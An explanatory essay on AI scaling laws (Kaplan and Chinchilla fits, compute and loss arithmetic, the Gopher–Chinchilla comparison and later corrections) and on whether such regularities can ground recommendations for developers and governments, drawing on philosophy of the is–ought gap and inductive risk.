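# Do scaling laws in AI training justify prescriptions for developers and governments?

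## What do scaling laws say, and who acts on them?

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size and to the data and computation used to train it. The best-known scaling laws describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers train many models of different sizes, measure the error of each, and fit a simple formula to the results. The formula is usually a power law, which means that multiplying a resource by ten multiplies the error by a constant factor, whether the model is small or large. A developer who trusts the formula can therefore estimate the error of a very expensive model before paying to train it.

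Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, that many developers and investors treat scaling laws as "useful empirical guidance" for major investment decisions. They attribute this to the relationship having held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but warn that the laws are empirical regularities, "not mathematical guarantees". The laws may stop holding at levels of compute or data beyond current experience, and they predict technical measures of a model, which may not track its economic return.

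### Parameters, tokens and compute

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The network takes in a stretch of text and produces a probability for every possible next token (a token is a common word or a fragment of a rarer one). During training, an algorithm slightly adjusts each parameter in the direction that would have made the actual next token more likely, repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens.

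All of this costs arithmetic. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out a rule of thumb for how much. Running one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network, to find out how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so the training compute C is roughly

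C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. Take Chinchilla, a language model that the AI company DeepMind built in 2022, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. By early 2026 the largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. The rule leaves out some smaller costs, but it is good enough for most purposes. When Chinchilla's developers, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models, their totals came within about 10% of it.

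### Loss, perplexity and the two stages of training

The error on the vertical axis of a scaling law is the pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the actual next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, the negative natural logarithm. For example, if the text reads "she stirred sugar into her tea", a model that gave "tea" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. At a probability of 0.01 the loss is 4.6, and at a probability of 1 it is zero. The model's overall loss, also known as cross-entropy, is the average over a large body of held-out text. The models of Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and a model that spread its probability evenly over all of them would have a loss of 10.8.

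Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of 7.4. At that level, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone picking among seven equally likely tokens. A good predictor of text can also be used to compress it, storing the same text in fewer bits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes the core of modern AI as training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data.

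Both of the classic scaling laws concern loss in pretraining, the first of two broad stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text as described above, over weeks or months and on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The second stage, post-training, turns the resulting "base model" into a usable product. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs and the training process rewards those that people prefer or that a program can check are right, such as answers to maths or coding problems. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, stresses that pretraining loss does not depend on post-training. Yet models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants during post-training, as he points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*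 (2026). Two models with identical pretraining loss can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do for a user. This difference matters more than it used to because, according to Bengio and colleagues, recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

### The two classic fits

For the 2020 study, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. The models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and the datasets from 22 million tokens to 23 billion. The researchers asked how the loss falls when one resource grows and the others are plentiful enough not to get in the way. They found a power law each time, with an exponent of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. The compute version reads

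L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.050

where L is the loss and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their data. The exponents are small, so returns diminish quickly. Doubling the number of parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, a cut of 5%, and doubling the data cuts it by about 6%. What impressed people was the regularity. On a graph with logarithmic axes a power law is a straight line, and this one stayed straight over eight orders of magnitude of compute. The shape of the network hardly mattered either: the researchers could change the ratio of its width to its depth forty-fold and move the loss by only a few per cent. Surveys of the field, such as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still present these exponents as the starting point.

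The compute law assumes the best model size for each budget, a sufficiently large dataset and efficient use of each training step. The constant C₀ has no deeper meaning, as Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge, because it changes with the vocabulary and the way text is split into tokens. Taken literally, the formula implies that the loss approaches zero as compute grows without limit, which cannot be right, because nobody can predict every next word of a text with certainty. The researchers saw no sign of the trend flattening at the top of their range but wrote that it must do so eventually.

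Hoffmann and colleagues built the floor into the equation. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N and D are again parameters and tokens. E is the floor, the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor, and it should correspond to the entropy of natural text, meaning its inherent unpredictability. The term A / N^α is the penalty for limited network size, and B / D^β is the penalty for limited training data. A and B set how large these penalties are, and α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Together the penalties make up the reducible loss, which more parameters and more data can remove. A computer search found the five constants that brought the predicted losses closest to the measured ones: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7,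 α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

With Chinchilla's own numbers, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163, or about 1.94. The floor makes up about 87% of that, and the limited data adds about twice as much to the loss as the limited size of the network. The two studies also disagreed about how to divide a budget. Kaplan and colleagues favoured much larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues favoured equal growth in parameters and data. Chinchilla tested the second view, and it outperformed Gopher, a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same compute. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) later attempted to refit the formula from a partial reconstruction of the original data.

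The word "law" can mislead. Hoffmann and colleagues had theoretical reasons for splitting the loss into three terms, but the theory, which covers simpler cases, suggested exponents of about one half, and the measured exponents were well below that. It remains unclear why the loss follows a power law at all, as *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) notes. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026), the leading hypothesis is that text and images themselves have a power-law structure, which networks learn as they grow. The same review says that scaling laws differ from the laws of physics, because the exponents in a scaling law can change with how researchers prepare the data, and even the form of the equation may be an artefact of how they fitted it. Each scaling law therefore describes a particular combination of architecture,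 optimiser, dataset and settings, and changing that combination may require a new curve.

### Ten times the compute

If a developer multiplies training compute by ten, total loss falls by about 11% under the first fit, because 10^−0.050 is about 0.89.

The second fit expresses loss in terms of parameters and data, so the effect of more compute depends on how the developer divides it between them. With the best split, both penalties shrink as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β). With the fitted values, αβ/(α + β) is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Since 10^−0.154 is about 0.70, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss.

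The 11% is a cut in the whole loss, because the first formula has no floor, while the 30% is a cut only in the part above 1.69, the reducible loss. The second result therefore doesn't mean that progress is nearly three times as fast. For example, using ten times Chinchilla's compute, with 2.8 times the parameters and 3.5 times the data, lowers the reducible loss from about 0.25 to 0.17. The total loss falls from 1.94 to 1.86, or roughly 4%, and perplexity falls from 6.9 to 6.4. The same improvement can be correctly reported as 30% or 4%. Comparing either figure directly with the 11% is even riskier, because the two teams used different text.

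The choice of measure matters even more for larger reductions in loss. Halving the total loss on the first fit takes about a million times the compute (2 to the power of 20), while halving the reducible loss on the second takes about ninety times. On the second fit, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss of 1.94, because half of that is far below the irreducible loss.

### Three trends that people run together

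In public debate, people often use "scaling laws" loosely to mean that AI keeps improving as companies spend more. At least three separate patterns contribute to that impression, and only one is a scaling law.

Kaplan, Hoffmann and their respective colleagues measured how loss changes with compute. The curve does not include dates, so it would be just as accurate if every developer stopped training tomorrow.

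Growth in training compute depends on budgets and chips, and nothing in the mathematics of neural networks requires it to continue. Bengio and colleagues put this growth at about fivefold a year for the most compute-intensive models. They report that the largest runs already cost around $500 million in computing resources alone, with projections of $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. The trend will last as long as someone is willing and able to pay for it.

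Another kind of trend plots capability against time. The best-known example is the length of software tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by the time a human professional needs for them. At a success rate of 80%, this length doubled roughly every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Because the trend is plotted against time rather than compute, it includes the effects of everything that changed over those years, such as larger training runs, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and more computation when the models are used.

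Together, the first two imply that total loss falls by about 8% a year, with compute growing fivefold each year and the recipe staying the same. Predicting the length of a software task from this also requires a link between loss and capability, and some recent evidence suggests that the link is loose. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarises results on many benchmarks in a single number, still rose over time at 52% of the pace of the best open models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). About half of the trend therefore continued without any improvement in loss. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading companies' closed models, but it is still hard to reconcile with treating a capability trend as a scaling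 law.

A fourth kind of chart has recently added to the confusion. In November and December 2026, Pachocki and Kaplan published graphs of pretraining loss over time at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively. These look like scaling laws because they plot loss as a falling line, but the horizontal axis is calendar time, so the line reflects both growth in compute and changes to the training recipe. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of two to six each year. Loss on such a chart could therefore keep falling for a while even if training budgets stayed the same.

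### Who acts on the curves

The most direct use of scaling laws is in designing models. Microsoft AI, for instance, says it used a "scaling-focused framework" to make pretraining decisions for *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). Investors also use them, and in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues argued that scaling laws "de-risk investments" in large models, even though specific abilities remain hard to predict. Scaling laws are also part of the background to rules that apply above a certain level of training compute, and *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for governing the most capable models, devotes an appendix to them. Industrial and export policy depends on the similar idea that a country with more chips can build more capable AI, which gives governments a motive to subsidise computing at home and keep advanced chips from rivals.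 The newest use is to slow development. Pachocki wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

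## What must be added to a regularity before it supports an "ought"?

A scaling law is a description, so it takes further premises to conclude from it that someone ought to build a larger model, restrict chip exports or stop training. Philosophers have argued for almost three centuries about what kind of premises those must be.

### Hume's observation

The usual starting point is a paragraph in Book 3 of David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740). Hume complained that writers on morality would argue about God or human affairs using "is" and "is not", then suddenly switch to "ought" and "ought not". Since "ought" expresses something new, he wanted them to explain how they had deduced it from statements of a quite different kind.

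Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, treats the gap between "is" and "ought" as a matter of logic, because a valid argument cannot draw out what its premises do not contain. For example, "God commands this action" implies that we ought to do it only if we add the moral principle that we ought to do whatever God commands. Likewise, "ten times the compute would cut the loss by 11%" does not imply "this company ought to buy ten times the compute". The argument would need a premise such as "this company ought to do whatever cuts its loss by 11%", which few people would accept without asking about the price.

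Hume's point requires only that people state the missing premise, so that others can examine it. Facts can still be relevant to decisions, and values need not be matters of taste. Pigden argues that someone can accept Hume's point and still believe in moral truths, or even hold that moral facts are a kind of natural fact.

### Prior's tea-drinkers

The logician Arthur Prior defended Hume's rule in 1949 but published several counterexamples to it in 1960. One starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either this is true or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because "A or B" follows from A whatever B is. Another starts from the premise that undertakers are church officers. It follows that if church officers ought to be reverent, then undertakers ought to be reverent. Both arguments are valid, and both have an "ought" in the conclusion but none in the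 premise.

Pigden answers that these arguments remain valid if their "ought" claims are replaced with claims about hedgehogs. If tea-drinking is common in England, then either it is common there or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. He calls a term "vacuous" in an argument if any other term of the same grammatical type could replace it without making the argument invalid. He then proves, for standard logic, that any descriptive term in a valid argument's conclusion that does not appear in the premises must be vacuous. If "hedgehog" does not appear in the premises, its meaning cannot affect whether they are true, so an argument that is valid with "hedgehog" remains valid with any replacement. Pigden therefore revises Hume's rule to say that no non-vacuous "ought" follows from an "is".

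The proof assumes that "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "and". In *Hume on Is and Ought*, Pigden reports that Gerhard Schurz proved a similar result for logics that give "ought" special rules, as long as those rules do not link facts to obligations. In such a logic, any argument from pure facts to a duty to smite the godless would equally support a duty to smite the godly. *Minding the Is-Ought Gap* also defends the principle against Prior by proving two new versions of it.

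The repaired rule is enough for scaling laws. From "ten times the compute cuts the loss by 11%", we can deduce that either this is so or governments ought to ban large models. But the deduction is equally valid with "subsidise" in place of "ban", so it can't help a government choose between them.

### Searle's promise

Searle (1964) made a more ambitious attempt in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*. In his example, Jones tells Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars." If Jones is serious, sober and not acting in a play, he has made a promise by saying these words. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones is under an obligation to pay Smith, other things being equal. People ought to do what they are obliged to do, other things being equal, so Jones ought to pay Smith. Searle maintained that the extra premises were only definitions, facts about English usage and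 ordinary empirical assumptions. He stressed that the conclusion does not depend on what Jones wants.

Judith and James Thomson object that "other things being equal" hides a moral judgement that nothing cancels or outweighs the duty. Searle's ready answer was to move the phrase into the conclusion. "Other things being equal, Jones ought to pay" is still an "ought", and Pigden agrees that this avoids the objection.

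R. M. Hare's reply is more damaging. He compared promising to a game, and argued that facts about what Jones said can show only what Jones ought to do according to the rules of that game. Pigden illustrates this with a duel. The Earl of Winchilsea publicly accused the Duke of Wellington of plotting to bring in "Popery", and Wellington challenged him. By the code of gentlemen, Winchilsea had to apologise or fight, but many people at the time understood the code and thought duelling barbaric. To show that Winchilsea really ought to have apologised or fought, we must add that people ought to obey the code. Likewise, Searle needs the premise that people ought to keep to the rules of promising. Searle's response was that obligations depend on consent, which Winchilsea had never given. Pigden replies that people throughout history have recognised obligations they never agreed to, such as those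 to parents and monarchs.

Hare's reply seems right, but Searle did identify an important way in which facts lead to duties. If a company has signed a contract to deliver a model, or a law requires it to report large training runs, then facts about what it has done help determine what it must do, because the contract or law supplies the rule. Nobody takes on an obligation by plotting loss against compute, so even if Searle's argument succeeded completely, it would not show that a scaling law by itself supports a recommendation.

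### Wanting the end

Most practical advice depends on a goal. Immanuel Kant called an instruction of this kind a "hypothetical imperative", such as "if you want to catch the train, leave now". Scaling laws can support such advice because they describe which inputs lead to which results. If you want the lowest loss for a fixed budget, Hoffmann and colleagues can tell you roughly how to divide it between parameters and data. Problems start when someone presents the advice as if it applied whatever the goal.

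Shackel, in *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity*, gives the example of a person who wants to poison a wealthy aunt. If anyone who wants to poison her ought to use cyanide, then it seems this person ought to give her cyanide, which is absurd. Philosophers call this problem bootstrapping, because the person appears to create a duty just by wanting something. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, rejects the idea outright, since a goal may be "pointless, stupid or harmful" and adopting it doesn't change that.

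Broome's solution depends on exactly what the requirement covers. Let E be an end and M a means that you believe E requires. There are two ways to state the principle:

- Narrow scope: if you intend E and believe that E requires M, then rationality requires you to intend M.
- Wide scope: rationality requires that (if you intend E and believe that E requires M, you intend M).

On the narrow reading, intending E is enough to require you to intend M. On the wide reading, which Broome favours, the requirement applies to the whole conditional, "if you intend E, you intend M", so it does not follow from your intending E that you are required to intend M. "Necessarily" works similarly. Necessarily, if Tom is a bachelor, he is unmarried. Tom is a bachelor, but it does not follow that he is necessarily unmarried, because he could have married last year.

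The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways to become consistent under the wide reading: intending the means, giving up the end, or giving up the belief that connects them. Suppose a company intends to build an AI system that can replace its human researchers, and believes that this requires a $10 billion training run. It can pay for the run, abandon the project, or look for evidence that a cheaper method would work, but it cannot reasonably keep both the plan and the belief while refusing to pay. A scaling law is evidence about whether the belief is true, but the choice between paying and abandoning the project depends on whether the project is worth $10 billion.

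Critics object that the wide reading treats these three responses as equally good. According to the encyclopedia, giving up the belief seems less rational than the other two. The company, for example, should not decide that a small training run will do just because a large one is expensive. This objection is reasonable if the wide reading is meant as a full account of rationality, but the inference from "you want E" to "you ought to do M" still fails, because giving up E remains an option. Broome is also unsure whether we always have a reason to be consistent in this way. He had earlier used "ought" for such requirements, but by 2005 he considered that careless.

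Things are different if E is something the agent really ought to pursue. An "ought" can then pass from the end to the means, but the main entry on the subject, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), describes several cases in which this goes wrong:

- You ought to take a job in Alaska, and flying would get you there. But the flight costs more than you would earn, and a merchant ship will take you for free.
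- The only way to improve a college's policy is to kill the old don who vetoes every change.
- Professor Procrastinate ought to review a book, and must accept the commission in order to do so. If he accepts, though, he will probably never write the review.
- A doctor is about to give a patient a drug that will relieve the pain. A second drug would first neutralise it and then combine with it to relieve the same pain, so adding it achieves nothing.

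A large training run may cost more than it brings in, a cheaper method may do the same job, and the run may impose risks on people who never agreed to them. The developer may also fail to turn a lower loss into a useful product, or another company may be about to provide the same benefit anyway.

### Six premises

A complete argument from a scaling law to a recommendation therefore needs at least six premises:

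1. The regularity holds.
2. It extends to the range in question.
3. Lower loss brings the capability that people want or fear.
4. That outcome matters enough to outweigh the costs.
5. No available alternative is better.
6. The agent is entitled to act.

The conclusion is that the agent ought to act. Here "ought" means what an adviser would mean by it, that the agent has most reason to act, all things considered.

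Premise 1 concerns the measurements, such as whether the fitted formula accurately describes the models researchers have trained. The later premises are bridge premises, added claims that help connect the regularity to the recommendation. Premise 2 is needed because decisions usually concern models larger than any in the data, and only some past patterns are a sound basis for prediction (philosophers call these "projectible"). The regularity must also hold after people have acted on it, and economists have long warned, in the Lucas critique and Goodhart's law, that acting on a regularity can break it. Premise 3 links the loss to a capability people care about, such as writing software or designing a pathogen.

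Premise 4 explicitly introduces values, because someone must decide how good or bad the outcome is and weigh it against the drawbacks of acting. Premise 5 compares the action with everything else the agent could do, including waiting. Premise 6 concerns authority, rights and moral limits. A company may spend its own money on chips but not take someone else's, and a government agency may be confident that a rule would help but lack the legal power to impose it. Anyone who thinks it wrong to expose the public to a serious risk without its consent will reject premise 6 for some training runs, whatever the expected benefits.

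Hardly anyone who cites a scaling law states all six premises. This is often harmless, since people routinely leave out obvious premises, but it matters when the unstated premise is the one in dispute.

### The same curve, three recommendations

Suppose that everyone accepts the first three premises for a particular training run. They agree that ten times the compute will produce a model that can find and exploit flaws in software far better than any existing system. They can still disagree completely about what to do:

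| Recommendation | Premise 4: why the outcome matters | Premise 6: who must be entitled to act |
|---|---|---|
| Build the model | Finding and fixing flaws is worth more than the run costs | The developer |
| Restrict rivals | A hostile state with this ability would do more harm than export controls do | The government that controls the chips |
| Halt | Attackers would gain more than defenders, whoever trains the model | A body with authority over every developer |

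The three camps can agree on all the data. Changing premise 4 turns the same forecast from a reason to build into a reason to restrict or halt. Once the recommended action changes, premises 5 and 6 also need reassessing, because a different agent is now choosing among different options. Someone who favours a halt, for example, has to show that it would work better than releasing the model to defenders first, and that somebody has the authority to impose it.

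It also follows that doubts about the curve don't favor any one side. If the loss stopped falling at larger scales, there would be less reason to spend billions on the next model, but also less reason to keep chips from a rival or to halt development out of fear of what the model could do. A critic of the AI industry who argues both that scaling has stopped yielding gains and that AI is about to cause a catastrophe needs to explain what, other than scaling, would lead to it.

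Someone can accept the regularity without adopting any of these three policies. Macgillivray (2024), who had worked on AI policy in the Biden administration, agreed in *What We Don't Know About AI and What It Means for Policy* that more data and compute had led to better capabilities for over a decade. But he thought nobody knew what future systems would cost or which abilities they would have. He therefore recommended flexible rules that did not depend on a particular forecast, with much of the attention on harms already happening, such as wrongful arrests.

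### How sure is sure enough?

People hold these premises with varying confidence, so they must also decide how much confidence is enough to act on. The classic discussion is Rudner's *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We demand much more evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever considered the problem in those terms. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk"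 for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, together with the harm that would follow.

The trade-off can be made exact using a standard rule of rational choice, which Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, calls the Bayes criterion: choose the action with the highest expected value. Let p be the probability that a hypothesis is true, and suppose that acting is right if it is true and wrong if it is false. Acting then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × the cost of acting wrongly. Not acting has an expected cost of p × the cost of wrongly not acting. The two are equal at the threshold

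p* = cost of acting wrongly / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of wrongly not acting)

and acting is the better choice whenever p is above p*. Each cost is the difference between what the agent gets and what the right choice would have brought.

Suppose an investor would lose 100 if an AI company fails and gain 300 if it succeeds. The investor should put in the money if the chance of success is above a threshold of 100 / (100 + 300), or 25%. Suppose also that a safety rule would impose a burden of 1 if it is unnecessary, while going without it would allow a harm of 99 if it is needed. A regulator should adopt the rule if the chance that it is needed is above 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%. If each puts the relevant probability at 10%, the investor should stay out and the regulator should act, without either being inconsistent or misreading the evidence.

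The relevant probability covers the whole chain of premises, so strong confidence in the curve may not be enough. Suppose the investor is 90% sure that the scaling law holds, 70% sure that it will extend to the next model if so, and 40% sure that the lower loss would then bring in enough revenue. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which is at the investor's threshold. If the last figure falls to 35%, the product is 22% and the investment is no longer worthwhile. The regulator might agree with the first two figures and see only a 5% chance that the lower loss would make the model dangerous. The product is then about 3%, still three times the regulator's threshold.

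Low thresholds deserve some suspicion, however, because they depend heavily on the estimated losses. If the safety rule also delayed useful medical research, the loss from imposing it unnecessarily might be 50 rather than 1. The threshold would then rise to 50 / 149, or about 34%, far above a 3% chance of danger. The formula also considers only two options, and it adds up losses without accounting for who bears them. In the regulator's case, developers and their customers may bear most of the burden while the general public avoids the harm. Premises 5 and 6 therefore still need separate arguments.

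For cases where nobody can defend a particular probability, Jeffrey discusses the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss. He thought it far too pessimistic as a general policy, though perhaps sensible in some situations that nobody had yet specified. Minimax also ignores how likely each outcome is. In the examples above, a regulator following minimax would impose the rule, because a loss of 1 is smaller than a loss of 99. But an investor following it would also invest, because 100 is smaller than 300, even if the company had almost no chance of succeeding.

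### Can researchers leave the values to others?

Jeffrey accepted that the required level of confidence depends on the stakes, but he drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner. He thought scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let the people who make decisions apply their own values. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough to justify vaccinating a pet monkey but not a child. If a scientist declares the vaccine safe or unsafe, either the doctor or the vet gets bad advice. The problem is worse for general laws, he argued, because people use them in many different decisions, and an error has different consequences in each.

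This describes scaling laws well. The investor with a threshold of 25% and the regulator with a threshold of 1% may read the same paper, and a range of predicted losses with probabilities attached is more useful to both of them than "the law will continue to hold". Jeffrey admitted that his view had serious difficulties, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probability of a hypothesis. His view also doesn't fit how scientists normally write, since physics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without adding a probability.

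Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is 10%, a scientist must accept the hypothesis that it is 10%, which again requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view.

In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas sides with Rudner and argues that values also enter much earlier, when scientists collect and classify data. Her main example is a 1978 study in which researchers gave rats dioxin, a toxic chemical, for two years and then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides and reached different conclusions about how many rats had liver cancer. A researcher who is unsure about a slide must still classify it as cancerous or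 not. Classifying too few slides as cancerous makes dioxin look safer and may lead to weak regulation, while classifying too many as cancerous may lead to needless restrictions. One of the later reviews, sponsored by industry, helped weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

Douglas gives another example that is closer to scaling laws. Toxicologists disagree about how to extend the curve that relates the dose of a carcinogen to its effect. Some assume the substance is harmless below a certain dose, while others assume the effect shrinks gradually towards zero. Researchers who fit scaling laws face similar choices. Kaplan and colleagues used a formula with no floor, while Hoffmann and colleagues included one, and the predictions diverge as compute grows. An investor has more to fear from a curve that overestimates what larger models will be able to do, while a regulator has more to fear from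 one that underestimates it. A researcher who publishes a single curve has to risk one of these errors.

Douglas does not think this closes the gap between "is" and "ought". She states that Hume's prohibition still stands and that values are not evidence. Values help people decide how much evidence is enough, but not what the evidence shows. Her argument also has less force for the loss itself than for dioxin. Researchers can publish their data along with several fitted curves, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice of curve. When someone trains the larger model, its measured loss will show which prediction was closest.

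Her argument is stronger when applied to premise 3. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model is dangerous, so evaluators have to decide what counts as a dangerous ability and how many successful attempts demonstrate it, much as the pathologists had to decide what counted as a tumour. Officials who must write a rule by a deadline will also want a clear answer. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that scientists who advise policymakers have to make value judgements for practical reasons of this kind. An adviser who tells a minister that a planned model is "unlikely to be dangerous" has already decided how low the probability of danger must be to count as "unlikely".

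## Do scaling laws tell a developer how large a model to build?

The simplest recommendation based on a scaling law concerns model size. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to train a larger model on less text. The developer can use the fitted loss formula to estimate which combination of model size and data gives the lowest loss.

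### Finding the best split

With a budget of C, the number of tokens is D = C / 6N. Putting this into the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues leaves a loss that depends only on N:

L(N) = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the size penalty falls and the data penalty rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel out, which is where the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying that derivative by N gives the condition

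α × (A / N^α) = β × (B / D^β)

At the best size, making the network 1% larger reduces the size penalty by as much as the matching 1% cut in data raises the data penalty. Solving for N gives

N = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)) × (C / 6)^(β/(α+β))

The best number of parameters therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)), and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, these exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55.

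Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the exponents in two ways that do not rely on this formula. First, they trained models of each size for several lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and found the bottom of each U-shaped curve of loss against model size. These two methods gave exponents for parameters of 0.50 and 0.49, and a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. All three methods suggest that parameters and data should grow at roughly the same rate.

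### Gopher against Chinchilla

Gopher, the larger model that Chinchilla outperformed, was trained on only about one token per parameter. The table shows the formula's predictions for both models, using the published constants, and the models' scores on two collections of tests. MMLU has exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench is a varied set of language and reasoning tasks.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
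|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Compute (6 × N × D) | 5.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Size penalty | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Data penalty | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench score | 54.4% | 65.1% |

The rule of thumb puts Chinchilla's training compute 17% above Gopher's, but a fuller count puts Gopher's at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, almost equal to Chinchilla's. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and worse in four. Its average score also beat the 63.4% that a panel of forecasters had expected of the best model in June 2023, more than a year later. It was also much cheaper to run because it was a quarter of Gopher's size.

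The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Chinchilla used a newer optimiser and split text into tokens slightly differently, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, they had predicted that a smaller model would perform better, and they tested that prediction with a training run that could have proved them wrong.

### Why the earlier advice was different

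Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that as compute (C) increases, the best number of parameters grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data only as C^0.27. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." For a thousandfold increase in compute, their exponents imply a model about 155 times larger, trained on about 6.5 times as much data. Equal growth would make both about 32 times larger.

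According to Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, the advice influenced the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, and of several later models. Most of these models trained on around 300 billion tokens, regardless of size.

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run, and Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so shorter runs ended before the rate had come down. A survey from October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, still gives a version of this explanation. Porian and colleagues tested it by reproducing the 2020 result and then correcting one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. These are their results on one of two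 datasets:

| Correction (cumulative, except where noted) | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (the 2020 set-up) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size (with a constant learning rate) | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

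The schedule had little effect. The largest change came from counting the final layer, which turns the network's output into a probability for each possible token. Leaving it out understates the compute of the larger models by about 10% and that of the smallest by about 90%. Because this error shrinks as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line, which is the exponent, whereas a constant percentage error would only shift the line.

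The warm-up caused a similar problem. Training normally starts with a very low learning rate that rises over the first steps. Kaplan and colleagues used 3,000 such steps for every model, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Some small models should have finished training by then, so they needed extra data to get past the warm-up. The best ratio of data to parameters therefore seemed to fall sharply as the compute budget grew, which suggested that additional compute should go into bigger models.

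(The raw exponent in the 2020 paper was 0.88. Kaplan and colleagues knew that their batches, the chunks of text processed in each step, were too large for small models, and corrected for this to reach 0.73. When Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser but left the other errors in place, they got 0.72.)

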